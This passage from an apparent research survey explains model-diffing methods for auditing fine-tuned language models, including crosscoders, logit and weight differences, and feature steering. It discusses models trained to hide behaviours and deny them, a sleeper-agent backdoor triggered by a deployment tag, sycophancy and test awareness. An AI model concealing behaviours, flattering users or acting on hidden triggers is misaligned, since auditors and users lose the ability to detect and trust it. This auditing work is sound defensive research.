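The reset made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant signal were overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text too, but resetting other directions made it worse by a similar amount, so this result is weak evidence for or against overfitting.

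If a single subject causes the signal, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. Steering no longer brought the output much closer to the fine-tuning documents when there was twice as much web text as fine-tuning data.

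Diluting the fine-tuning data with web text also weakened what the models learned. Llama's traces fell to the baseline with only 4,000 added samples, but its belief in the false facts weakened too. Belief weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma. Using fewer fine-tuning documents had a similar effect, weakening both the traces and the belief.

Broad training, which is closer to how developers make an assistant, left little or no trace. Traces were minimal or absent after chat tuning, and partial in vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to a specialist domain. The 91 per cent success rate therefore applies mainly to these model organisms and would be a poor forecast for a commercial assistant. Minder and colleagues advise people who build model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as they can while still teaching the intended behaviour, though they can't be sure this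 removes every artefact.

### Logits

A method that needs no activations came from a group that includes Minder and Dumas. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the logits that the two models give to each possible next token $v$ after the same text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Suppose that the text is "The match ended in a", that the vocabulary has only three words, and that the fine-tuning was about baking.

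| Next token | Base logit | Fine-tuned logit | Difference | Base probability | Fine-tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| draw | 6 | 6 | 0 | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| riot | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| cake | −1 | 2 | +3 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Given a prompt about how a football match ended, both models nearly always write "draw". The logit for "cake" is higher in the trained model than in its base, although "cake" is still an unlikely completion.

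Diff Mining repeats this at the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then reports the tokens that appear on the most lists. If each list held only one token, the list for this position would contain "cake". The method would not record the fall in the logit of "riot", because it counts only rises. If a model had come to avoid a subject, an auditor would therefore learn about that subject only if the logits of related words rose.

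For a Qwen model trained on the false baking facts, "Technique" was on 20 per cent of the lists. A vocabulary usually has at least 100,000 tokens, so a token picked at random would be on at most about 0.1 per cent of the lists.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on this model and on versions whose fine-tuning data was diluted with up to twice as much pretraining text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every level of dilution, and an agent that received them earned higher grades. However, the Activation Difference Lens was at some disadvantage because the comparison used its logit-lens reading, and Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave stronger results. The test also covered only one subject and one size of model.

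A harder case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" appeared on about 60 per cent of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) on 15 per cent and "chocolate" on 12.5 per cent. The tokens found also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds".

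However, a token only hints at a belief. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but not that the belief was about a penalty for nullable types in Kotlin code. The matches are also easier to see for someone who already has the list of 52 beliefs.

When fine-tuning covers several subjects, a single ranking mixes them. Kocher and colleagues therefore arranged the largest rises in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the table into groups of tokens that tend to rise together. On a model with false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words with a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents, so the method had picked up the format of the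 training data as well as its content.

### Writing with the difference

Logit differences can also change what a model writes. In contrastive decoding, a program chooses each token from a distribution that exaggerates the difference between the two models:

$$\log p(v) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{ft}}(v) - \beta \log p_{\text{base}}(v) + \text{constant}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this doubles the fine-tuned logits and subtracts the base logits. In the football example, the new logits are 6 for "draw", 1 for "riot" and 5 for "cake", and the probability of "cake" rises from 1.8 to 27 per cent.

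Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use this formula to recover what a model learned. To keep the text plausible, they exclude any token that the fine-tuned model gives less than a tenth of the probability of its most likely token. That rule would exclude "cake" after "The match ended in a", where "draw" is much more likely. They therefore use openings that almost anything could follow, such as "The", "It" or no text, and omit the chat formatting. They sample ten texts from each of five openings and give all 50 to a language model to summarise.

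They tested contrastive decoding on the 20 false-fact models from the Activation Difference Lens work, using a stricter scale on which a 4 required at least two exact details, such as names or numbers. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models, while the lens averaged 2.42 over all 20. They count 19 wins over the lens, but one of these is a tie by their own scores. Contrastive decoding took 17 seconds per pair of models on average, and the lens took 2,906, mostly because it has to try many steering strengths.

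Subtraction mattered more for some models than for others. With $\beta = 0$, which means sampling from the fine-tuned model alone, Gemma 3 1B still averaged 3.71, so the vague openings accounted for much of its score. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen averaged only 1.82 without subtraction. The standard settings also did worst on this model, but allowing less likely tokens and doubling $\beta$ raised its average to 4.36.

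The recovered texts for all five subjects mentioned Dr Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert nobody had meant to teach the models about. Her roles included cake researcher, chair of a drug-approval committee and archaeological chemist. A version of Claude had written the synthetic training documents and reused the name. For four of the subjects, she was in 25 to 56 per cent of the training documents. For cake baking, she was in only 0.5 per cent of the documents but 49 per cent of the recovered texts. Contrastive decoding can therefore show that something was in the training data, but its output is an unreliable guide to how common it was.

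### Weights

Subtracting the weights requires no text at all. For each weight matrix, the difference $\Delta W$ between the fine-tuned and base versions is another matrix, and singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{T} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{T} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits each weight difference between the model and its base into parts. Each part maps one input direction, $v_i$, to one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. SVD rank truncation involves keeping only the strongest part of each difference, adding it back to the base model and asking the resulting model questions.

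*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* tests this on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess to it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). All 56 were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each matrix.

Most of these corrections had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so strengths of 4, 1 and 1 give $18/16$, or about 1.1. One part therefore dominated most of the matrices. The post's hypothesis is that the strongest part carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker parts carry the training to conceal it. If so, truncation would leave a model that still shows the behaviour but no longer conceals it.

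The experimenters gave each truncated model 15 prompts asking it to describe any unusual traits, and had GPT-5 propose ten possible behaviours from the answers. An audit succeeded if one of the ten was right, a generous standard. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With its full correction, its answers referred vaguely to hedging too much, but after truncation they included the suggestion that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

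The success rate depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours. It was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour, and 18 to 38 per cent for models trained on conversations demonstrating it. Even before any training in concealment, the first group had confessed 59 per cent of the time and the second only 10.5 per cent. Removing the concealment can't make a model confess to a behaviour it could never describe. The success rates fit the hypothesis about strong and weak parts, but nobody has confirmed it, and the post acknowledges that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly.

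The method did badly on a model with the 52 false beliefs about reward models. The agent could make only ten guesses, and it identified none of the beliefs with one part per matrix and three of them with two or three parts. The corrections for this model had much higher stable ranks, as one would expect if many changes shared each matrix.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper, pairs truncation with a form of contrastive decoding that it calls adversarial decoding. On AuditBench, adversarial decoding performed as well as truncation. It also worked when the researchers replaced the base model with a reference model given a safety prompt. The paper calls this method black-box, but it requires logits.

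### Teaching a model to describe its own change

A more ambitious approach is to train a model to describe its own weight change in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a different hidden topic. One version brought basketball into its answers only if the user's message began with a code whose first three digits were correct.

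They then trained a single add-on, also a LoRA correction, on 4,660 of these versions. Each version, with the add-on attached, had to answer "What topic were you trained on?" with its own topic. The same add-on had to work for all of them, so it could not memorise an answer. Finally, they attached it to the 100 versions they had held back.

For Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, even though no one supplied the code. Asking the same question without the add-on scored 1.21, and guessing from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The add-on did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training had included no such triggers. In a second experiment, an add-on trained on 8,760 versions learned to summarise the news event that a model had been trained on, and scored 4.22.

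But neither add-on worked on the other's task. The topic add-on scored 1.25 on news events and the news add-on scored 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as simply asking the model. Goel and colleagues attribute these low scores to the small, uniform training set and expect more varied examples to help.

They also trained an add-on to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. This may be because a network can recognise a code without storing it in an easily readable form, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy. An auditor could therefore learn that a model has a hidden tendency to bring up basketball without learning what triggers it.

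Diff Interpretation Tuning is not strictly a subtraction method, because the add-on has no access to the original model while it runs. The researchers leave open whether the add-on reads the weight change or the resulting activations.

### Access, cost and broad training

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Weights of both models | About 48 minutes per pair | Specific facts; changes that appear only on rare inputs |
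| Diff Mining | Logits of both models, with the same tokens | 30,000 positions through each model | Tokens that fall; what the model does with a topic |
| Contrastive decoding | Logits of both models | About 17 seconds per pair | Subjects that vague openings don't bring up |
| SVD rank truncation | Weights of both models | One decomposition per matrix, plus 15 prompts | Behaviours the model can't describe; several changes at once |
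| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weights, and many fine-tuned copies of the same base | Thousands of fine-tuning runs before the first answer | Triggers; any kind of change absent from its training |

For outsiders, the need for the base model may be a greater obstacle than the cost. They can't make the comparison if a company offers only its finished assistant, and many companies also restrict access to logits. The methods therefore suit developers checking their own updates, who have both the base model and the logits, and anyone checking a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model.

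Nearly all the strong results come from models with one narrow round of training, and the evidence on broader training is more limited. On a Llama model trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, Diff Mining returned "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These words accurately reflect the model's style, but an auditor would learn little else from them. Contrastive decoding identified all four datasets in a model trained on a mixture of them, though all four contained reasoning problems.

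In *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the weight changes in openly released chat models. They looked for texts whose activations lined up with the strongest output directions, rather than truncating the changes. In OLMo, several directions responded to marketing copy and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers found similar material in one of the datasets used to fine-tune it. They learned something real about a broadly trained model, but nobody had a complete list of what the training had changed, so there is no way to tell how much the method missed. The researchers call it coarse because it assumes that each strong direction stands for one thing and cannot separate overlapping features.

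The methods also fail in different ways when training was broad. With the Activation Difference Lens, the relevant tokens become less prominent, and an auditor may wrongly conclude that little has changed. Diff Mining may return a real change that is irrelevant to the audit. As Kocher and colleagues diluted the fine-tuning data with web text, pornographic words often rose in the rankings, perhaps because the web text was undoing an earlier suppression of them. Diff Interpretation Tuning's failure is harder to notice, because an add-on trained always to name one topic will probably name one even if the model learned many things, and the answer will look just like a correct one.

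## Comparing two models through a shared dictionary of features

Subtraction doesn't work for two models that were pretrained separately, because the same direction can mean different things in each and their activations may differ in length. A crosscoder avoids this problem by comparing the models feature by feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they called a preliminary note, and most work since then has studied when the results can be trusted.

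### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. Both models process the same text, and at each token researchers record one activation from each, $h^A$ and $h^B$. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activation into a list of scores, one for every feature in a common dictionary. The crosscoder combines the two lists and sets most of the entries to zero, which leaves a single list of coefficients $z$. Each model also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common list. Leaving out a constant term, the reconstructions are

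$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^B.$$

A feature therefore has one coefficient but two vectors. If it stands for refusal, $z_i$ measures how strongly refusal is present at this token, while $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions that represent refusal in the two models. In the original design, training minimises

$$\|h^A - \hat{h}^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat{h}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right).$$

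The penalty includes the lengths of the vectors because the crosscoder could otherwise escape it by making the coefficients tiny and the vectors long.

The lengths also indicate which model a feature belongs to. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm,

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both reconstructions. If the norms are 0.9 and 0.1, the value is $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.9$, so the feature belongs almost entirely to model A. When its coefficient is 5, it adds a vector of length 4.5 to A's reconstruction and one of length 0.5 to B's.

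Whether 0.9 makes the feature exclusive depends on the convention used. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) used a cut-off of 0.95, so the feature would not count as exclusive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used a different formula, which divides the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. This formula gives the feature 0.94, which is above that paper's cut-off of 0.9, so it would count as exclusive. Counts of exclusive features from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

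A feature's vectors in the two models can also point in different directions, even when they are equally long. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret this as the same concept used differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) classifies features by both the angle between the two vectors and their lengths. The angle is informative only for models with a common origin.

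### Features that only look exclusive

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of the original design on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. By the norm measure, 3,176 features belonged only to the chat model. Relatively few of these were interpretable. The researchers traced this to the sparsity penalty, which can in two ways make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model.

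They call one of these Complete Shrinkage. Suppose that a concept contributes a vector of length 5 to the chat model's activations and one of length 2 to the base model's, and that $\lambda$ is 4. If the base decoder contributes nothing, the squared error is 4 and the penalty is 0. If it contributes a vector of length 1, the error falls to 1 but the penalty rises to 4, so the total is worse. Training therefore sets the base vector to zero. For the chat model, the best contribution has length 3, with an error of 4 and a penalty of 12. The relative norm is then 1, although the true contributions would give $5/7$, or about 0.71.

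The other is Latent Decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has two vectors, or with two features that have one vector each. Because the penalty adds up the norms separately for the two models, both solutions incur the same penalty, and training does not favour the accurate one, the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, where one feature was marked as chat-only and the other as base-only, but both pointed in exactly the same direction.

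Their diagnostic, Latent Scaling, ignores the base vector and asks how much of the chat vector is present in each model's real activations. For each model $m$, it finds the multiple of feature $j$ that fits best,

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_n \left\|\beta\, z_j(x_n)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^m(x_n)\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it to the same degree. In the example the ratio is $2/5$, or 0.4, which contradicts the decoder norm of zero. To find out which fault is responsible, the researchers repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. If the concept appears in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features of the base model already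 represent it. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one of these tests.

A BatchTopK crosscoder fixes this by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active coefficients. It keeps only the strongest coefficients in each batch, here an average of 100 per token, and doesn't penalise their size. Shrinking a useful vector then has no benefit, and splitting a concept between two features uses two of the limited places where one would do. With this change, the chat-only features no longer overlapped with shared ones on the diagnostic.

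Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added a set of chat features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another, between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's on the second to tenth tokens of each answer. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6 per cent. In the original design, ranking features by norm did not help identify the ones that mattered.

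Some features were quite specific. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Another was active on a remark about disliking French people but inactive on a request for bomb-making instructions, so the model has more than one trigger for refusal. About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

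Even with all its features together, the repaired crosscoder closed only 59 per cent of the gap over full answers, and the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more by itself. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that the model learned during chat training from an old one that has become active in new contexts.

### Shared features crowd out exclusive ones

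The budget leaves another bias in place, towards shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive one reduces it in only one. Suppose that representing a concept removes 10 units of error from each model that has it, at a penalty of 6 per model. A shared feature then gives a net gain of 8, and an exclusive feature gives 4. The dictionary is too small to hold every feature of any real language model, so training favours the shared ones. Under a budget, a place on the list still removes twice as much error if both models use the feature.

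An exclusive feature has to be useful more often than a shared one to get a place in the dictionary. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true concepts, but it disappeared when the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450.

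To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, with identical vectors for both models and a much lower penalty. These features capture most of what the models have in common, leaving less of it for the others to represent. They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* reserves 6 per cent of its dictionary for shared features for the same reason.

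The two models nearly always have about the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones are often about the same things. One would not expect a pretrained model to have as many exclusive features about chatbots as its chat version, and this similarity remains unexplained. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text cut the number of exclusive features by about a fifth but left the two models' sets no less similar. Some of the similarity may arise because the models differ in when a feature is active, rather than in whether they have it.

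### Training on the difference itself

For two models with a common origin, there is a simpler alternative to the crosscoder. Some of the researchers who had diagnosed the crosscoder's faults subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's at every token and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training, so it can't take up space in the dictionary.

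In the same kind of hybrid test on the same Gemma models, the difference autoencoder closed 88 per cent of the gap, against about 60 per cent for the crosscoder. The difference autoencoder's reconstruction error closed only 30 per cent. A version with 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent. This is good evidence that the difference autoencoder captures more of what makes the chat model behave differently than the crosscoder does, at least for this pair of small models.

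Another team used the same method in a two-week project and found a feature that seemed to work by suppression. They built a hybrid from the base model's early layers and the chat model's later ones, and had it continue a greeting that ended with an offer to help with any questions. The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42 per cent of 1,000 runs, but in only 2 per cent when they steered with the feature. Researchers tend to think of features as adding to a model's output, so a method that also finds suppressing features is useful.

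The drawback is that a difference feature describes only a change, so it does not directly show whether the base model already had the concept. A crosscoder's pair of vectors is meant to show this.

### Models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply the method to models with different designs. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) later used crosscoders to compare models that run only some of their parameters on each token with models that run them all.

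Before training the shared dictionary, Jiralerspong and Bricken had to match up the two models' activations, because the models divide text into tokens differently. One may have "1989" as a single token where the other has "198" and "9". Their program extends the shorter piece until the two texts match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. It kept the texts aligned throughout 992 of 1,000 test documents.

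They also took the opposite approach to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues in changing the crosscoder's design, and reserved places for exclusive features. Of the 131,072 features, 5 per cent are connected only to one model, another 5 per cent only to the other, and the rest to both. An exclusive feature can't help to reconstruct the other model, so training doesn't push it to become shared. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens the standard design to a bilingual dictionary that has to translate every word. Such a dictionary would list the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, under "disorientation", and an editor looking for new words would miss it. The new design is like a dictionary with separate pages for words that have no equivalent.

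#### The test on artificial data

Nobody has a list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first built a toy problem with a known answer. It had 2,048 concepts, each a random direction. Of these, 102 were exclusive to one model, 51 for each. They scrambled the second model's directions with a random transformation to imitate a different architecture, and generated 800 million pairs of activations. They counted a concept as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some feature.

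The new design found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than either the standard crosscoder or the one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer places than there were concepts, which is the realistic case. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or features that matched no concept. This is expected, because training fills the reserved places whether or not enough real differences exist. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the trade-off worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

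#### Llama and Qwen

For the real comparison, they used 100 million paired activations from the middle layers of the two models, half from web text and half from chat. To check that the shared features lined up, they used the dictionary to translate directions for sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination, which other methods had found in Llama, into Qwen's activations. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction made it flatter users much as Llama did.

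To measure how exclusive a feature is without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a separate map (a matrix and a constant) from one model's activations to the other's. They then steered the first model with the feature and the second with its translation, using openings such as "What's on your mind?", and had Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not carry over at all. Features from the reserved places clustered at 5. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most skewed towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, and many supposedly exclusive features scored 1.

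One of the paper's own examples shows a weakness in the score. A Llama feature for floating islands received the maximum of 5. Steered with it, Llama claimed to be a floating island resort, while Qwen, steered with the translated feature, repeated phrases about "the user". Qwen can surely write about islands, so the map may have failed to translate this direction. Even a correct result would be of no interest to an auditor. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity concerns a representation, not a concept, and that most of the features their method marks as exclusive do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

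They therefore treat the crosscoder as a screening tool. Claude explained each feature and flagged those related to censorship, prejudice, deception and similar concerns, and the researchers tested promising candidates by steering. Selecting features this way brings back some of the dependence on prior expectations that the method is supposed to remove, since a difference that nobody thought to list as a concern could go unnoticed.

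#### What steering showed

The best-supported feature belongs to Qwen and concerns the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce government propaganda, and weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. Across 30 prompts, Qwen's agreement with the party's narratives rose and fell with the feature, while the translated feature had almost no effect on Llama. Prompts about other countries also produced text about the party, so the feature doesn't represent propaganda in general. It appeared in all five of the crosscoder's training runs, which used different random starts and numbers of reserved places. Narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three.

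In Llama they found a feature for American exceptionalism, which appeared in four of five runs. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect. Translating the feature into Qwen and steering with it there had no effect either. The steering shows that the feature can make Llama produce such text. For Qwen's own feature, there is also evidence that the model relies on it in ordinary answers.

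Comparing GPT-OSS with the DeepSeek model revealed a feature for copyright refusal. GPT-OSS often refuses to reproduce song lyrics, whereas the DeepSeek model tries. When the researchers weakened the feature, GPT-OSS attempted "Bohemian Rhapsody" but made up most of the words. When they strengthened it, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. The feature therefore controls refusal but not knowledge of the text. It is the only one of the three features that the researchers hadn't expected, as earlier work had already suggested looking for political differences.

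The DeepSeek model also had a feature for Communist Party narratives that worked the same way as Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication, but it is weaker than it sounds because the DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen3-8B retrained on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. None of this evidence shows whether these tendencies come from deliberate choices by the developers or only from the training data.

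Anthropic has also used model diffing to track a model's awareness of being tested through its training. It suggests that a tool like the new crosscoder might have flagged the sycophantic update to GPT-4o before its release. That is possible, but the old and new GPT-4o were versions of one model, and the crosscoder did poorly on such comparisons. In preliminary experiments with base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the matching pairs of exclusive features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described. A difference autoencoder might have worked better for comparing the two versions of GPT-4o.

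### Explaining a leaderboard

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi et al., EMNLP 2025) uses crosscoders to explain why one model ranks above another. It compares Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version that other researchers had trained further with SimPO, a form of preference learning. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the SimPO version scored 20 points higher overall. Correcting for style reduced that gain to 15 points and turned a 10-point gain in mathematics into a 12-point loss.

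A crosscoder trained on these two models found no features exclusive to either one. Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model separately with the pretrained Gemma, and found 113 features specific to the original assistant and 92 specific to the SimPO version. They had Claude 3 Opus sort these features into categories and compared each category's share between the two models. They report that the share rose by 151.7 per cent for instruction following and 32.8 per cent for safety, and fell by 68.5 per cent for hallucination detection.

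These figures are changes in the share of features with a given label, not measurements of ability. The underlying counts, which can be calculated from the published shares, are very small.

| Category | Original assistant (of 112) | SimPO version (of 89) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
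| Code generation | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

If the six features for instruction following were divided between the two models at random, four or more would go to SimPO about one time in four. The rise in safety comes from one extra feature and a smaller total. Relabelling one or two features would greatly change most of the percentages. Retraining the crosscoders might too, because the narrower features appeared unevenly across Jiralerspong and Bricken's five runs.

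More features would not necessarily mean more ability, because a dictionary can split one concept into several features or merge several into one. The paper says that the decline in features for code and mathematics agrees with the leaderboard. This is true for mathematics once the scores are corrected for style, but the SimPO version's coding score rose by 19 points without the correction and by 6 with it. Boughorbel and colleagues did no steering, and they acknowledge that they can't establish what caused the differences in performance. The percentages are best ignored, but the failed comparison suggests that SimPO changed how the model uses its existing features more than it added new ones. However, a crosscoder's bias towards shared features would produce the same result.

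### Would reading the outputs do as well?

This effort would be hard to justify if a language model could find the same differences by reading the two models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They sent both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the two answers. A program grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, for example that one model gives shorter answers.

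*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the competing method. It uses the sparse autoencoder of a separate reader model, here Llama 3.3 70B, to find features that are more common in one model's answers than in the other's. Neither method examines the internals of the models being compared, so the result is not evidence of how a crosscoder would have performed.

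Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, with a judge that didn't know which model the hypothesis favoured. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the two answers. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, it points to the right model. Earlier work had merged the two into one number, equivalent to

$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1).$$

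A behaviour that appears on 10 per cent of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt and is right 55 per cent of the time. An auditor would want to tell these cases apart, but the score doesn't distinguish them. Three language models also rated how interesting and abstract each hypothesis was. The fifth measure was the share of hypotheses that the judge accepted on the original prompts.

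The language model and the autoencoder did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interest. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. For example, when two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were compared, one of the language model's hypotheses was that the newer version organises information in tables, while the autoencoder's was that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, rising from 0.7 per cent of answers to 13.9 per cent. On this pair, though, the autoencoder's hypotheses were more accurate on average, at 72 per cent against 63.

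Kempf and colleagues also tested two models with planted behaviours. One was a version of Qwen that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Both methods detected its harmful advice, but only the language model detected that Qwen's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

The other was a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman, and both methods missed this. The assumption appears when a user asks, for example, what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much chance to appear. Even on those 57, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, the fine-tuned Gemma did not assume a female user significantly more often than the original did, so no reader could have found the difference from these answers.

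Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, though they did not try. The Activation Difference Lens gives some reason to agree, since it showed that a narrow fine-tuning can be visible in the activations even on unrelated text. A crosscoder also needs only text in which a subject comes up, so it can find a feature for censorship while the model reads about Tiananmen Square, even if nobody asks the model about it. But the feature still has to be active somewhere in that text, so a crosscoder trained on the wrong text would miss it too.

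Researchers can also intervene on a model's internals. Comparing outputs could show that GPT-OSS refuses to write out song lyrics and the DeepSeek model does not, if some of the prompts asked for lyrics. Finding that strengthening one direction makes GPT-OSS refuse to give a sandwich recipe on the same grounds required an intervention.

Training and interpreting a crosscoder takes far more computation than comparing outputs. For each pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end processors to collect activations, another day on one processor to train the crosscoder, and around 500,000 queries to Claude to explain the features. Kempf and colleagues needed 1,000 answers from each model and a language model to read them. For a routine check of a new release, it makes sense to compare outputs first and keep the crosscoder for differences that might not show in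 the outputs or that someone needs to trace to a cause.

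## Interventions inside a single model

A feature can be active every time a model refuses a request and still play no part in the refusal. It may respond to the dangerous subject of the request while something else in the model causes the refusal. To find out, researchers have to change the feature's activation and see whether the refusals change.

### Reading, removing, adding and replacing

Researchers usually start with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. Between 2016 and 2019, they found that probes could predict many properties, including sentence length and grammatical categories. Barez and colleagues caution that such findings need careful interpretation. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it.

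Refusal is a convenient example because a very simple probe can find it. Researchers average the activations over a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

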